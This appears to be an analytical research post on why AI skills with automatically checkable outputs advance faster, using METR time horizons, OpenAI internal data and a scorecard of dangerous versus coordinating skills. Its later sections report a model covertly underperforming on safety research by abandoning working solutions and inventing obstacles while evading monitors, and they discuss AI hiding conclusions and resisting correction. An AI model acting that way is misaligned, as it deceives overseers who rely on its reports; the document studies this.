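Multiplying the factors makes sense because a perfect check does little if nobody trains on it. But the formula probably counts economic value twice, since economic value matters mainly by attracting training attention. The formula also implies that a skill with almost no data or economic value can't advance far, but formal proof did. A simpler formula, which multiplies checkability by the effort companies put into training, fits the evidence on chess and formal proof better. Data and demand still matter in this version because they make training cheaper or more attractive.

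### How sales and checks strengthen each other

The explanations are also hard to separate because each cause increases the others. A company that buys a coding tool can see within days whether the code runs, so it can pay with confidence. The seller spends part of the income on more practice problems and better tests, which improve the tool and attract more buyers. A buyer of strategic advice may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, so trust and sales grow slowly.

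Suppose that coding and contract review start with equal sales, and that developers reinvest the same share of sales in each. Training works better for coding because its outputs are easier to check, so coding sales grow by 50% a year and contract review sales by 20%. After five years, coding sales are 7.6 times their starting level and contract review sales 2.5 times, so coding receives three times as much training money. Someone comparing the two fields then would see more progress where spending was higher and might credit coding's whole lead to demand, even though the fields originally differed only in checkability.

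Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite an economic model by Farboodi and colleagues in which doing a task generates training data, the data improves the AI, and people then use the AI for more of the task. Checkable tasks gain most in this model because their records show which attempts succeeded.

Money can also make work more checkable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe start-ups that build virtual workplaces, with an email inbox, chat accounts and a web browser, where a model can practise office jobs. Meta has begun recording employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents. If enough companies pay for this, office work could gain practice environments like those coding already has, and AI's progress at office work would then be partly due to demand and partly to checkability.

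Companies also have to choose between fields. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (April 2026), Kantrowitz asked why OpenAI had shut down video generation and was preparing a single application for business and coding. OpenAI had seemed to be winning with consumers. Commercial demand could explain the change, but so could checkability, because people judge a video largely by taste and a program mostly by whether it works.

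### When a weak model makes a task look uncheckable

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an August 2026 post, raises the possibility that causation runs the other way, with tasks coming to look checkable once models are good enough at them. In its test, 12 models from three years of releases each had three attempts to reproduce an experiment from a well-known 2018 paper on AI safety.

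In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six in total. A correct reproduction has to train the judge and build the search procedure the debaters use to plan their moves. The author listed 14 requirements and counted how many each attempt met.

Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole. Early models wrote code that barely addressed the problem. Later ones left placeholders for the hard parts, and o3 made subtler errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 largely succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but the skill seemed to appear suddenly when judged by complete success.

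If a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently half the time, it meets seven on average but meets all 14 only 0.006% of the time. At 80% for each requirement, it meets all 14 only 4% of the time, and at 95%, 49% of the time. Most of the visible jump in complete success therefore comes from the last few improvements on the individual requirements.

The author's stronger claim is that in 2023 the task itself would have seemed unsuitable for training with automatic rewards, because no attempt was good enough for a check to distinguish it from the others. If this happens often, someone who scores checkability today will rate tasks as checkable partly because models have become good at them, which will make the link between checkability and progress look stronger than it is.

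This objection applies to the grading row of the verifiability scale, which depends on how often a model succeeds, but not to agreement or delay. The 2018 paper had already described the experiment, so people could have agreed on the 14 requirements in 2023. A better model won't make experts agree on whether a minister should have accepted a trade offer, or make the consequences arrive sooner. It could still help people write a more detailed rubric, because partial successes show which details matter. The evidence comes from only one task, and the author both wrote the requirements and judged the attempts. Newer models may also have seen published versions of the experiment.

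METR's coding data offer a small check on whether pass-or-fail marks were hiding progress in code quality. Even when METR gave partial credit, counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models scored about half as well as on the tests and improved about 10 points a year more slowly.

### Dividing the credit

When causes amplify each other's effects, no single percentage of coding's lead can be assigned to each. Suppose that heavy training without a good check would improve a skill by 2 points, a good check with little training by 1, and both together by 12. Removing the check would reduce the gain by 10 points and removing the heavy training would reduce it by 11, which adds up to more than the total gain of 12.

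The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, averages what each cause adds over every possible order of introducing them. The check adds 1 point if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, averaging 5.5. Training adds 2 or 11, averaging 6.5, and the two shares add up to 12. Nobody has measured these four quantities for a real skill. Doing so would require training a skill heavily with and without a good check, and lightly with and without one.

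Until someone runs that comparison, a reader can still judge the explanations by scoring parts of a job instead of whole occupations. Scoring them before looking at how well AI does them guards against the problem in the 500-lines post. The most informative cases are those where someone changed one cause and kept the others fixed. Rad and colleagues did this by reversing their checker's verdicts while keeping the same model, problems and amount of training. Training with an accurate checker raised the share of problems solved by 8.0 percentage points, while training with one no better than chance raised it by 0.6. The chess work changed how much attention the field received without changing how checkable it was, but it also gave the model help from a chess network.

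This evidence makes it very likely, perhaps 90%, that better checks speed up learning in their own right. It is nearly as likely that a company's choice of what to train on decides which checkable skills benefit, given how differently leading models played chess. It is much less certain that checkability is the largest single cause of coding's lead, though a probability of about 60% seems reasonable. The quality gap within coding and the neglect of elegant code support that explanation, while the weak evidence on speed and the high feasibility scores for clerical work count against it. These figures are judgements, and someone who gave more weight to METR's comparison of only the best models could reasonably put the last one below 50%.

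Plentiful public data seems to matter least of the four factors, beyond the level that pretraining already provides, because formal proof advanced without much public data. AI developers' familiarity with a field is the hardest to rule out, since they understand nearly every fast-moving field. But choosing which experiments to run is as familiar to them as any skill, and Greenblatt expects models to need years to match top experts at it.

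Jobs such as power plant operator and railway conductor could better separate the effect of checkability from that of plentiful data. Both score high on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index because the work has clear outcomes and is easy to simulate, but it produces little text and few AI developers know it well. If a company builds good simulators for such jobs and models quickly become expert at them, plentiful text and developers' familiarity with the work will look much less important. If models struggle despite heavy training, coding's head start probably owed more to its decades of published work than the evidence from formal proof suggests.

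## How far gains on checkable tasks carry over to the rest

Training a model on code and mathematics may also make it better at giving advice. If its advice improves nearly as much as its code does, the quality of each skill's own training signal hardly matters, and dangerous skills and coordinating skills should improve at about the same pace. If its advice improves much less, the skills that programs can check will pull further ahead every year. The argument's fourth premise is that these gains carry over only in part, and there was little data to test this until late 2026.

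### How practice on code could improve advice

One way gains carry over is through longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards a model for working at length, because longer attempts succeed more often, and this habit isn't specific to mathematics. In Metaculus's spring forecasting contest, the version of each model that reasoned for longer beat the other version in all eight comparisons, which would happen by chance once in 256 contests. Forecasting therefore seems to benefit from a habit that models acquired largely on problems with answer keys.

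Gains can also carry over through error correction. A model trained on code learns to look for its own mistakes and go back to fix them. Suppose a draft program contains 100 errors, and running the tests lets the model fix 90% of the remaining errors on each pass. Two passes leave one error. Now suppose the model applies the same habit to a negotiating strategy that also contains 100 errors. It can spot contradictions and wrong sums but not a misjudgement of the other side, so it fixes only 30% of the remaining errors on each pass, and two passes leave 49. The habit has carried over completely, but it removes only about half as many errors.

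Long tasks also require general agent skills, such as keeping notes, searching documents and following complicated instructions. These skills should carry over well to office work and research, but some work needs abilities that practice on code doesn't teach. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that models' horizons were fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. A program can often check whether an agent has clicked the right things on a screen, so a missing training signal is probably not the main reason for the gap in computer use.

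### A ratio for measuring transfer

One can measure transfer by dividing a group of models' progress on unchecked tasks by their progress on checked ones. Both need the same unit, and doublings of the time horizon are the most convenient. Suppose that over a series of models the horizon rises from 4 hours to 32 on checked tasks (three doublings) and from half an hour to 2 hours on unchecked tasks (two doublings). The transfer ratio is then 2/3, and the checked horizon has grown from 8 times the unchecked one to 16 times. With a ratio of 1, it would have stayed at 8 times.

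Percentage points would be a poor unit for comparing gains, because a score moves quickly when a test is about the right difficulty and hardly at all when it is far too hard or too easy. Using the same models for both kinds of task also matters, since comparing one company's coding with another's judgement would mix transfer with differences between the companies.

The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks. Between one model and the next, developers also improve pretraining and train on ratings and rubrics, which could raise unchecked skills too. A ratio of 0.7 might be 0.3 from training on checkable tasks and 0.4 from everything else. But the total is the right number for predicting when a skill will arrive.

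Some older evidence points to a ratio near 1. METR found similar exponential trends when it measured horizons in other fields, though at very different levels. Models had also improved at about the same pace on the messier and tidier tasks in its original suite. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, which resembles real work most closely, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been METR's main result. But a low success rate that rises at the normal pace means that models are behind, not that they are falling further behind. In any case, programs scored the messy tasks too, so these tasks count as checked work.

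### METR's update of 20 November 2026

With its update, METR tried to measure both kinds of work. Kinniment and colleagues kept the basic method. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, they added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended.

The longer tasks were overdue. Understanding AI pointed out earlier in the year that METR needs a mix of tasks a model can and can't do to measure its ability, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones available. It was unclear whether the rapid progress of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

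Progress on checkable tasks did not slow when measured with the larger suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. METR measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or about 3.3 times a year.

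The level of the time horizons is still less certain than their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A possible bias from METR giving its harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did so, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and progress would have been faster than the trend suggests.

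Some of the open-ended tasks called for the judgement a researcher needs. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people in METR's comparison. Accounts of the evaluation-design results differ. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. According to Faisal, no model cleared the bar.

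METR's own labels are a better guide here than a count of useful designs, because the labels record change, while the count can stay at zero even as the designs steadily improve. The labels show that judgement of this kind improved over the year, but not how fast. Nobody knows how many doublings of a time horizon lie between "clearly below" and "borderline above", so the update gives no transfer ratio for its most interesting tasks. Matt Putz of METR, who contributed to the update, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but thought that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

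In METR's June evaluation, Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that none of the public models METR had tested could solve. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. On a task with an automatic score, those choices are already made for the model. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

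### Figures from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies also record what happens when their staff give agents ordinary work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

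A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, looks at where the agents' performance is uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
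| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An intern that can do a few days' work therefore fails, or needs help, on most half-day tasks. The two reports are compatible, because "under human direction" allows a person to step in and "can carry out" doesn't imply a particular success rate.

Success rates also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Checkability alone doesn't explain this gap, since inference code can be tested and its speed measured. But inference code has many parts running at once, and Greenblatt expected self-checking to help less with such software. The monitoring tasks may also have been easier or shorter.

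Agents that fail this often can still be valuable, because a failed attempt matters little when an expert can spot it quickly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on autonomous coding agents.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with the horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. With the best model available on 1 September, the prediction was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from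 June to October than the forecasts implied. He attributes part of the gap to benchmark designers choosing tasks that a machine can mark.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to the two bands in the table, and placing each band at its midpoint on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
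| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The second row agrees well with Naam, but the first gives a very different picture of the same work. The horizons diverge because success now depends less on task length. In March, doubling the length of a task cut the odds of success in half, while in October it cut them by only about 37%. If the change in the curve's steepness is just noise, both horizons double about every 3.5 months. Compared with METR's 3.6 months, the 50% horizons then give a transfer ratio between 0.7 and 1. This estimate is crude because it rests on four percentages and METR's trend also covers other companies' models.

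The 80% horizon is the worse of the two guides to ability on this kind of work. Some office tasks can't be finished without a person, because the request is unclear or someone has to approve a decision. If that is true of a quarter of tasks, no model can succeed at 80% of them, and the 80% horizon stays near zero however good the agents become. It still matters to people who want to leave agents unsupervised, because they need the work to succeed nearly every time. Naam's addendum discusses the objection about impossible tasks, and also the objections that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used.

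The two sides of Naam's comparison also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a task, as a freelance contractor would be, and says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert in the job would take. OpenAI's bands presumably refer to its own researchers, who know the code. If a newcomer needs three times as long, 2.2 hours of work at OpenAI counts as 6.6 hours by METR's measure, and the gap between a 40-hour week and OpenAI's figure shrinks from 18-fold to 6-fold. The 26.7-hour prediction is less directly supported, because Naam derived it from index scores instead of from tasks that METR ran. The critique therefore shows that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do alone in a real company. The case for a widening gap is weaker, because it depends on the choice of success rate.

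### Rising together, or a lower curve

In June 2026, Anthropic treated the AI skills it tracks as rising together, while Toby Ord expected tasks without checks to follow a lower curve.

Anthropic's view has a good deal of support. Forecasting and persuasion both reached expert level without much visible training on their own signals, and horizons in different fields have followed similar trends. But the skills a company can track are mostly those that can be scored. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied results on 212 benchmarks, among other information. METR added a few tests of its own, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a test of conceptual argument. If scores on all 212 benchmarks rise together, that is strong evidence of progress on tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence of progress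 in choosing a research direction, which few of the benchmarks are likely to measure.

Ord's expectation fits both the maintainers' verdicts on code that passed its tests and Mythos 5's poor choices in open-ended research. But "a lower curve" could mean two things. If the curve is lower by a constant factor, unchecked skills reach every level that checked ones have reached, after a fixed delay. If it also rises more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. Anthropic's view also allows a constant difference in level, as long as the skills improve at the same rate. The two positions conflict only if Ord's curve is flatter as well as lower, or if Anthropic expects the levels to be close.

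### Why the measured gap may be too large or too small

Noisy graders make progress on unchecked tasks look slower than it is. Suppose graders pass 20% of bad work and reject 30% of good work. If a model's share of good work rises from 20% to 40%, the share they pass rises only from 30% to 40%. The measured gain is half the real one, so a true transfer ratio of 1 would be measured as about one half. If graders also raised their standards as models improved, the measured gain would be even smaller.

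Weak prompting probably also leaves models further below their best on open-ended tasks than on automatically scored ones. METR tunes its set-up for each model on a small group of practice tasks before the main test. With an automatic score, testers can compare dozens of set-ups in an afternoon, but when an expert must read every result, they may try only two or three.

A model may also do less than it can. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (4 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. The drop was associated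 with the model's ethical doubts. For many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right.

On METR's curve, a fall from 16% to 10% corresponds to a horizon about half as long, or three to four months of progress at the current pace. That is small compared with an 18-fold gap, but it could distort comparisons between neighbouring models, especially since the effect was new in Astra and had grown during reinforcement learning. The effect matters more where nobody can check the work. OpenAI could measure the shortfall because it had matched coding tasks with graded items, but a model that held back on strategic advice would appear to be bad at it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour even on code.

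Other errors make the gap look smaller than it is. People who judge open-ended work can mistake a persuasive report for a sound one, as the hurried judges in Wen and colleagues' study did, so some apparent progress in judgement may be progress in presentation. Benchmarks of checkable work stop showing improvement once models are close to the top score, which hides part of the lead on that work. METR also says it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. This leaves out work where nobody expects progress soon, and any gap would probably be widest there.

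The time horizon may be the wrong measure in some fields. METR's January note describes SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs on which OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs. If task length doesn't predict success, one can't fit a horizon to the tasks or use horizons to calculate a transfer ratio.

### A fixed delay or a widening gap

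The pace matters more than today's gap. Suppose the horizon on checked tasks is 40 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months, and the horizon on unchecked tasks is 18 times shorter. If the unchecked horizon doubles every D months, it will take D × log₂(18) months to reach 40 hours. The table also shows the delay at 2,000 hours, about a year of a person's work, which the checked horizon would reach in 20 months.

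| Transfer ratio | Unchecked horizon doubles every | Delay at a week of work | Delay at a year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 0.72 | 5 months | 21 months | 29 months |
| 0.5 | 7.2 months | 30 months | 50 months |

In the first row, models will do as well on hard-to-check tasks in 15 months as they do on checkable ones today. In the last row, the lag is more than four years by the time models can do a year's checkable work. The gap today is 18-fold in every row, so a single comparison of finished models can't show which row is right.

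The evidence so far favours a ratio between 0.5 and 1. OpenAI's internal data give 0.7 to 1 for ordinary research tasks, many of which a colleague could easily check. The ratio is probably lower for judgement. Greenblatt guessed that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, which he thought advanced two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. That would put the ratio for judgement between about a third and a half. METR's labels for evaluation design show improvement but can't confirm or refute his guess. It is therefore reasonable to expect a fixed delay for work that is merely messy and a widening delay for work whose quality experts dispute, though the evidence for the widening delay is much thinner.

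Better data would take time even with good tests. After a year, a horizon on unchecked tasks that doubled every 5 months would be about half as long as one that doubled every 3.6 months, and noisy grading could easily hide a difference of that size. Testers could sharpen the comparison by saving older models' work and having the same experts grade it alongside new work, without knowing which model produced which. Any change in the experts' standards would then affect every model equally. If the experts also graded checkable work in the same sessions, testers could use the automatic test scores to measure how often the experts were wrong.

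## Comparing dangerous skills with coordinating skills

Dangerous and coordinating skills can be compared row by row because each skill has a training signal, an easier substitute for that signal, and some record of progress. The result depends heavily on which version of a skill one scores.

### A scorecard for ten skills

The first five skills in the table are dangerous and the last five help people coordinate. Each has two scores on the verifiability scale, which runs from 0 to 3. The first score is for a version that developers can practise at scale, and the second is for the version with the most at stake.

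| Skill | Training signal | Cheap substitute | Main distortion | Measured progress | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exploits | a crash or a captured secret | ordinary programming practice | sealed tests have no defenders who react | a model trained without attack material still scored 81% on a hacking test | 3, 1–2 |
| Weapons-relevant biology | a laboratory experiment | written questions, simulators | answer keys contain only what experts know | beats most virologists on paper, but gave novices no clear gain in a 2025 trial | 1, 0 |
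| Persuasion | opinions before and after a talk | reward models, simulated listeners | more false claims | beats champion debaters by text, but the effect fades | 1, 0 |
| Long unsupervised work | tests of the finished product | tests the model writes itself | passes the tests but fails the user | about a week of human work on well-specified tasks | 2, 0 |
| AI research | whether the next model is better | benchmarks, small experiments | benchmarks flatter the model | probably doubled Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks, with people still choosing directions | 2, 0 |
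| Forecasting | the event itself | past events, market prices | leaked answers, copied prices | level with professionals on ordinary questions | 1, 0 |
| Negotiation | what the deal is worth to each side | assigned points in simulated talks | bigger shares, fewer deals | a trained buyer more than doubled its share of each simulated deal | 2, 0 |
| Mediation | whether the agreement lasts | approval of a draft | vague drafts | preferred to human mediators in low-stakes discussions | 1, 0 |
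| Monitoring compliance | a confirmed violation | planted violations | misses methods no tester thought of | unknown on a real agreement | 3, 0 |
| Strategic advice | the outcome of the decision | expert ratings, rubrics | convincing but wrong advice | mostly unknown | 0, 0 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Persuasion gets 1 for practice because a paid conversation costs a few dollars, and even that score assumes that the noise in single answers averages out over many listeners. Long unsupervised work gets 2 because an attempt can take most of a day. Biology gets the score of an ordinary laboratory test. Written biology questions would score 3, but training on them can't reward a discovery.

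Nine of the ten skills score 0 in the version that matters most, meaning software can't yet grade a weapons programme, a takeover plan or a peace treaty. Almost all of the difference between the dangerous and coordinating skills is in the practice versions.

### How the ranking moves

One way to measure that difference is to compare the practice score of each dangerous skill with that of each coordinating skill. The dangerous skill scores higher in 12 of the 25 pairs, lower in 6 and the same in 7. If each tie counts as half, the dangerous skills lead in 62% of the pairs, where 50% would mean no lead. The next table repeats the count after changing the lists.

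| Change | Share won by dangerous skills |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Persuasion counts as a coordinating skill | 71% |
| Biology gets the score of its written questions | 72% |
| Finding software flaws counts on both lists | 53% |
| The same, with safety research and pathogen screening added to the helpful list | 46% |
| Strategic advice left out | 53% |
| Finding exploits, long work and AI research left out | 40% |

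With ten skills and hand-assigned scores, these percentages show only which way each choice pushes the result.

Moving persuasion off the list of dangerous skills would widen the gap between dangerous and coordinating skills in training signals but narrow it in measured results. Persuasion has one of the weaker signals on the dangerous list, so removing it raises the share of dangerous skills with strong signals. But it is also the skill outside software in which AI has most clearly beaten human experts. Without it, the dangerous list would have little measured success beyond software and written biology questions.

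The defensive rows come from work for the research organisation Forethought. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) lists better information security, automated AI safety research and monitoring for pandemic pathogens among the applications that reduce risk. Pathogen screening could score 3 because testers can hide dangerous DNA sequences among harmless orders, and the checkable parts of safety research should score 2, like other AI research. This count is generous to the helpful side, since repairs are harder to check than flaws and GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research. These skills also protect people without helping them agree, so someone concerned specifically with coordination could reasonably leave them out.

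Three of the dangerous skills are forms of software work. As the last two rows of the table show, the coordinating skills are ahead without those three, and removing only strategic advice nearly eliminates the dangerous skills' original lead. The claim that dangerous skills systematically have better signals therefore depends on strong signals for software work and weak signals for strategic advice.

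The skills in those few rows could still cause serious trouble. AI research speeds up everything else, and strategic advice affects how well people use the other coordinating skills. Also, a single dangerous skill may be enough for a catastrophe, while a treaty may need foresight, bargaining and monitoring together. Even with no difference in training signals, if all ten skills arrived at random times over ten years, the first dangerous one would arrive after about 1.7 years on average and the last coordinating one after about 8.3, a gap of more than six years. If any two coordinating skills were enough, the second would arrive after about 3.3 years, and the gap would be under two. People can do some of the coordinating themselves, so the smaller gap is probably closer to the truth.

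The scores matter more if progress on checkable skills transfers less to other skills. If transfer is complete, a skill with a poor training signal stays about 15 months behind, based on the earlier estimate for research work. If such a skill instead improves at half the pace, two years of progress at the current rate would multiply the length of checkable tasks AI can complete by about 100 and the length of other tasks by about 10. Strategic advice, sustained planning and the discovery of new weapons would all fall ten times further behind. Low transfer therefore widens software's lead over everything else, and it makes the dangerous list look worse mainly because three of its rows are software skills.

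### Wei Dai on judgement that lags behind technical skill

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, fears that AI will be able to build more powerful AI before it can judge whether that is wise. In an interview, Forethought asked Dai whether the philosophical and strategic competence of the leading AI models must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

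In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai describes high-level strategy and philosophy as having "sparse or absent feedback from reality" and as depending on people's evaluations for a training signal. On this argument, even an AI that sincerely wants to help would, by default, reason too poorly about philosophical questions to guide people through the transition to more powerful AI. The damage could be permanent. A government can usually reverse a bad economic policy, but it might not be able to reverse a mistake about which values to build into systems that run much of the world.

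Safety training could make the problem worse. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai considers an AI trained to be certain that it should adopt human values. It might suppress reasoning that raises doubts about this, or keep its own values out of the discussion and so reason badly about AI values in general. It might also realise that its certainty is unjustified and hide that conclusion. Dai sees a similar conflict between good judgement and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

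Dai earlier hoped to improve AI's philosophical competence, but that may be too hard. Strategic competence looks easier to improve because it is clearer what good strategy is, and because developers can train models on simpler strategic problems first. A sufficiently competent AI might see that letting AI systems improve their successors is too dangerous while nobody knows how to do it safely, and it could help people negotiate a pause. Dai prefers this to having an AI refuse such work on its own, because a company could easily train the refusal away.

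The plan assumes that AI systems near human ability are already aligned, meaning that they want what their developers intended. Dai acknowledges that if they aren't, better strategy would help them take over. A commenter on Dai's post objected that plenty of people already recognise that building superintelligence now is unwise, but they can't get the rest of the world to act on it. If so, a wise AI that reached the same conclusion would add little unless it could also persuade people who distrust one another or find a deal they had missed. Another commenter feared that companies would train their models until they were biased against accurate estimates of the risk. This seems plausible, since nobody could score the estimates quickly enough to expose the bias.

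### General progress as the remedy

Others expect strategic competence largely to track models' general ability, as Goldhaber did in a comment on Dai's post. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* argues that AI advisers with reliable, shared methods for finding the truth could identify threats to humanity and help people respond together. But trust in these advisers would not come by default. Someone would have to check their methods, audit them and build institutions around them.

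Forecasting is the best precedent for this view. Wilson gives the AI team's average score against the Metaculus professionals in each season, where 0 would be a tie:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In mid-2025 AI appeared to be falling further behind, but less than a year later the gap had almost closed. Among individual forecasters, professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer.

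AI forecasting improved faster than many forecasters expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group in the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, extrapolating from a year of scores, had expected parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July the institute reported that parity had probably arrived.

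This is good evidence that a coordinating skill with a slow signal can catch up quickly, but weaker evidence about strategic advice. Forecasts eventually come true or don't, so Metaculus could measure the gap closing and developers could tell which changes to their forecasting systems helped. An adviser's judgement might improve just as quickly without anyone being able to show it, and a government would then have little reason to rely on it.

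### How much a small speed-up can change

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people can influence which AI skills arrive first. AI is improving so fast that a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, so a modest effort to speed up a protective skill could bring it about before the danger it addresses. They think this work has received too little attention and suggest that perhaps 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk should already be focusing on it.

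They expect the speed-up from outside effort to depend on market demand. Where customers are eager, companies will build the tool anyway, so outside effort might bring it forward by only weeks or months. Where the market is weak, outside effort could bring it forward by many months or even years. An AI adviser for treaty negotiators probably has a weak market.

Forecasting again gives a rough idea of the size of the lead. Alexander reports that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, which start-ups have built by adding tools and instructions to AI models. This lead is substantial because, at the current pace, the length of software task that a model can finish roughly triples in six months.

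A boost changes which skill arrives first only if it is larger than the gap between them. A six-month boost would put a skill that is four months behind into the lead, but it would close only 40% of a 15-month gap and 12% of a 50-month one. The claim that small boosts can change the order is therefore most plausible where the gap is small, as with compliance monitoring or the repair of software flaws. It is least plausible for strategic advice, where the delay may be longest and is hardest to measure.

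A coordinating skill can also arrive before a dangerous one and still be too late to help. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that people need time to build systems that use it. An AI that detects forbidden training runs is of little use until governments have agreed to share records from their data centres, and that negotiation could take longer than building the detector.

### Building tests for coordination

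Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's first proposal is to collect data and define scoring schemes for the skills that need them. A good metric speeds up progress on a skill by making automated training possible and giving developers a target. They point to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which could learn by playing itself because the rules determine the winner.

Forecasting still lacks tests for conditional questions and for forecasts of AI progress. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute expects a better measure of conditional forecasting within a few months. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes two possible tools for strategic awareness that would use such a skill. One would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine, at a superforecaster's level, and the other would let people explore where a course of action might lead. The first can be scored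 on settled questions, but a vivid scenario can't be scored that way, so a tool that did both could give well-tested forecasts alongside scenarios that are persuasive but untested.

In negotiation, the difficulty is deciding what to count. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses profit as the reward for a seller that has to find the buyer with the largest budget, partly because human raters tend to reward agreeable language over sound strategy. But MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports on a competition in which warmer agents got better results against other AI agents. Scoring the results, unlike rating the conversation, lets a developer find out when warmth helps.

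Profit still doesn't measure how the other side fares. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*, reports that before sending its own agents into negotiations, Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party. Lawyers' norms could become part of a scoring scheme, but they would bring in lawyers' assumptions about what opponents owe each other, and rival governments don't owe each other the same things as opponents in court.

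Strategic advice needs a different approach because nobody knows what the best decision would have been. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of identified errors. An expert can see that a memo overlooked a deadline, or treated a guess as a fact, without knowing what the right decision was. Training against such errors should make advice more careful. It would help less with advice that avoids every known mistake but still misjudges the other side. The examples would also come disproportionately from decisions that ended badly.

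Test-writers may not be competent to judge the highest levels of skill. Another Forethought interview discusses whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. People can recognise a better chess player because they lose to it, but they might think a better philosopher was wrong.

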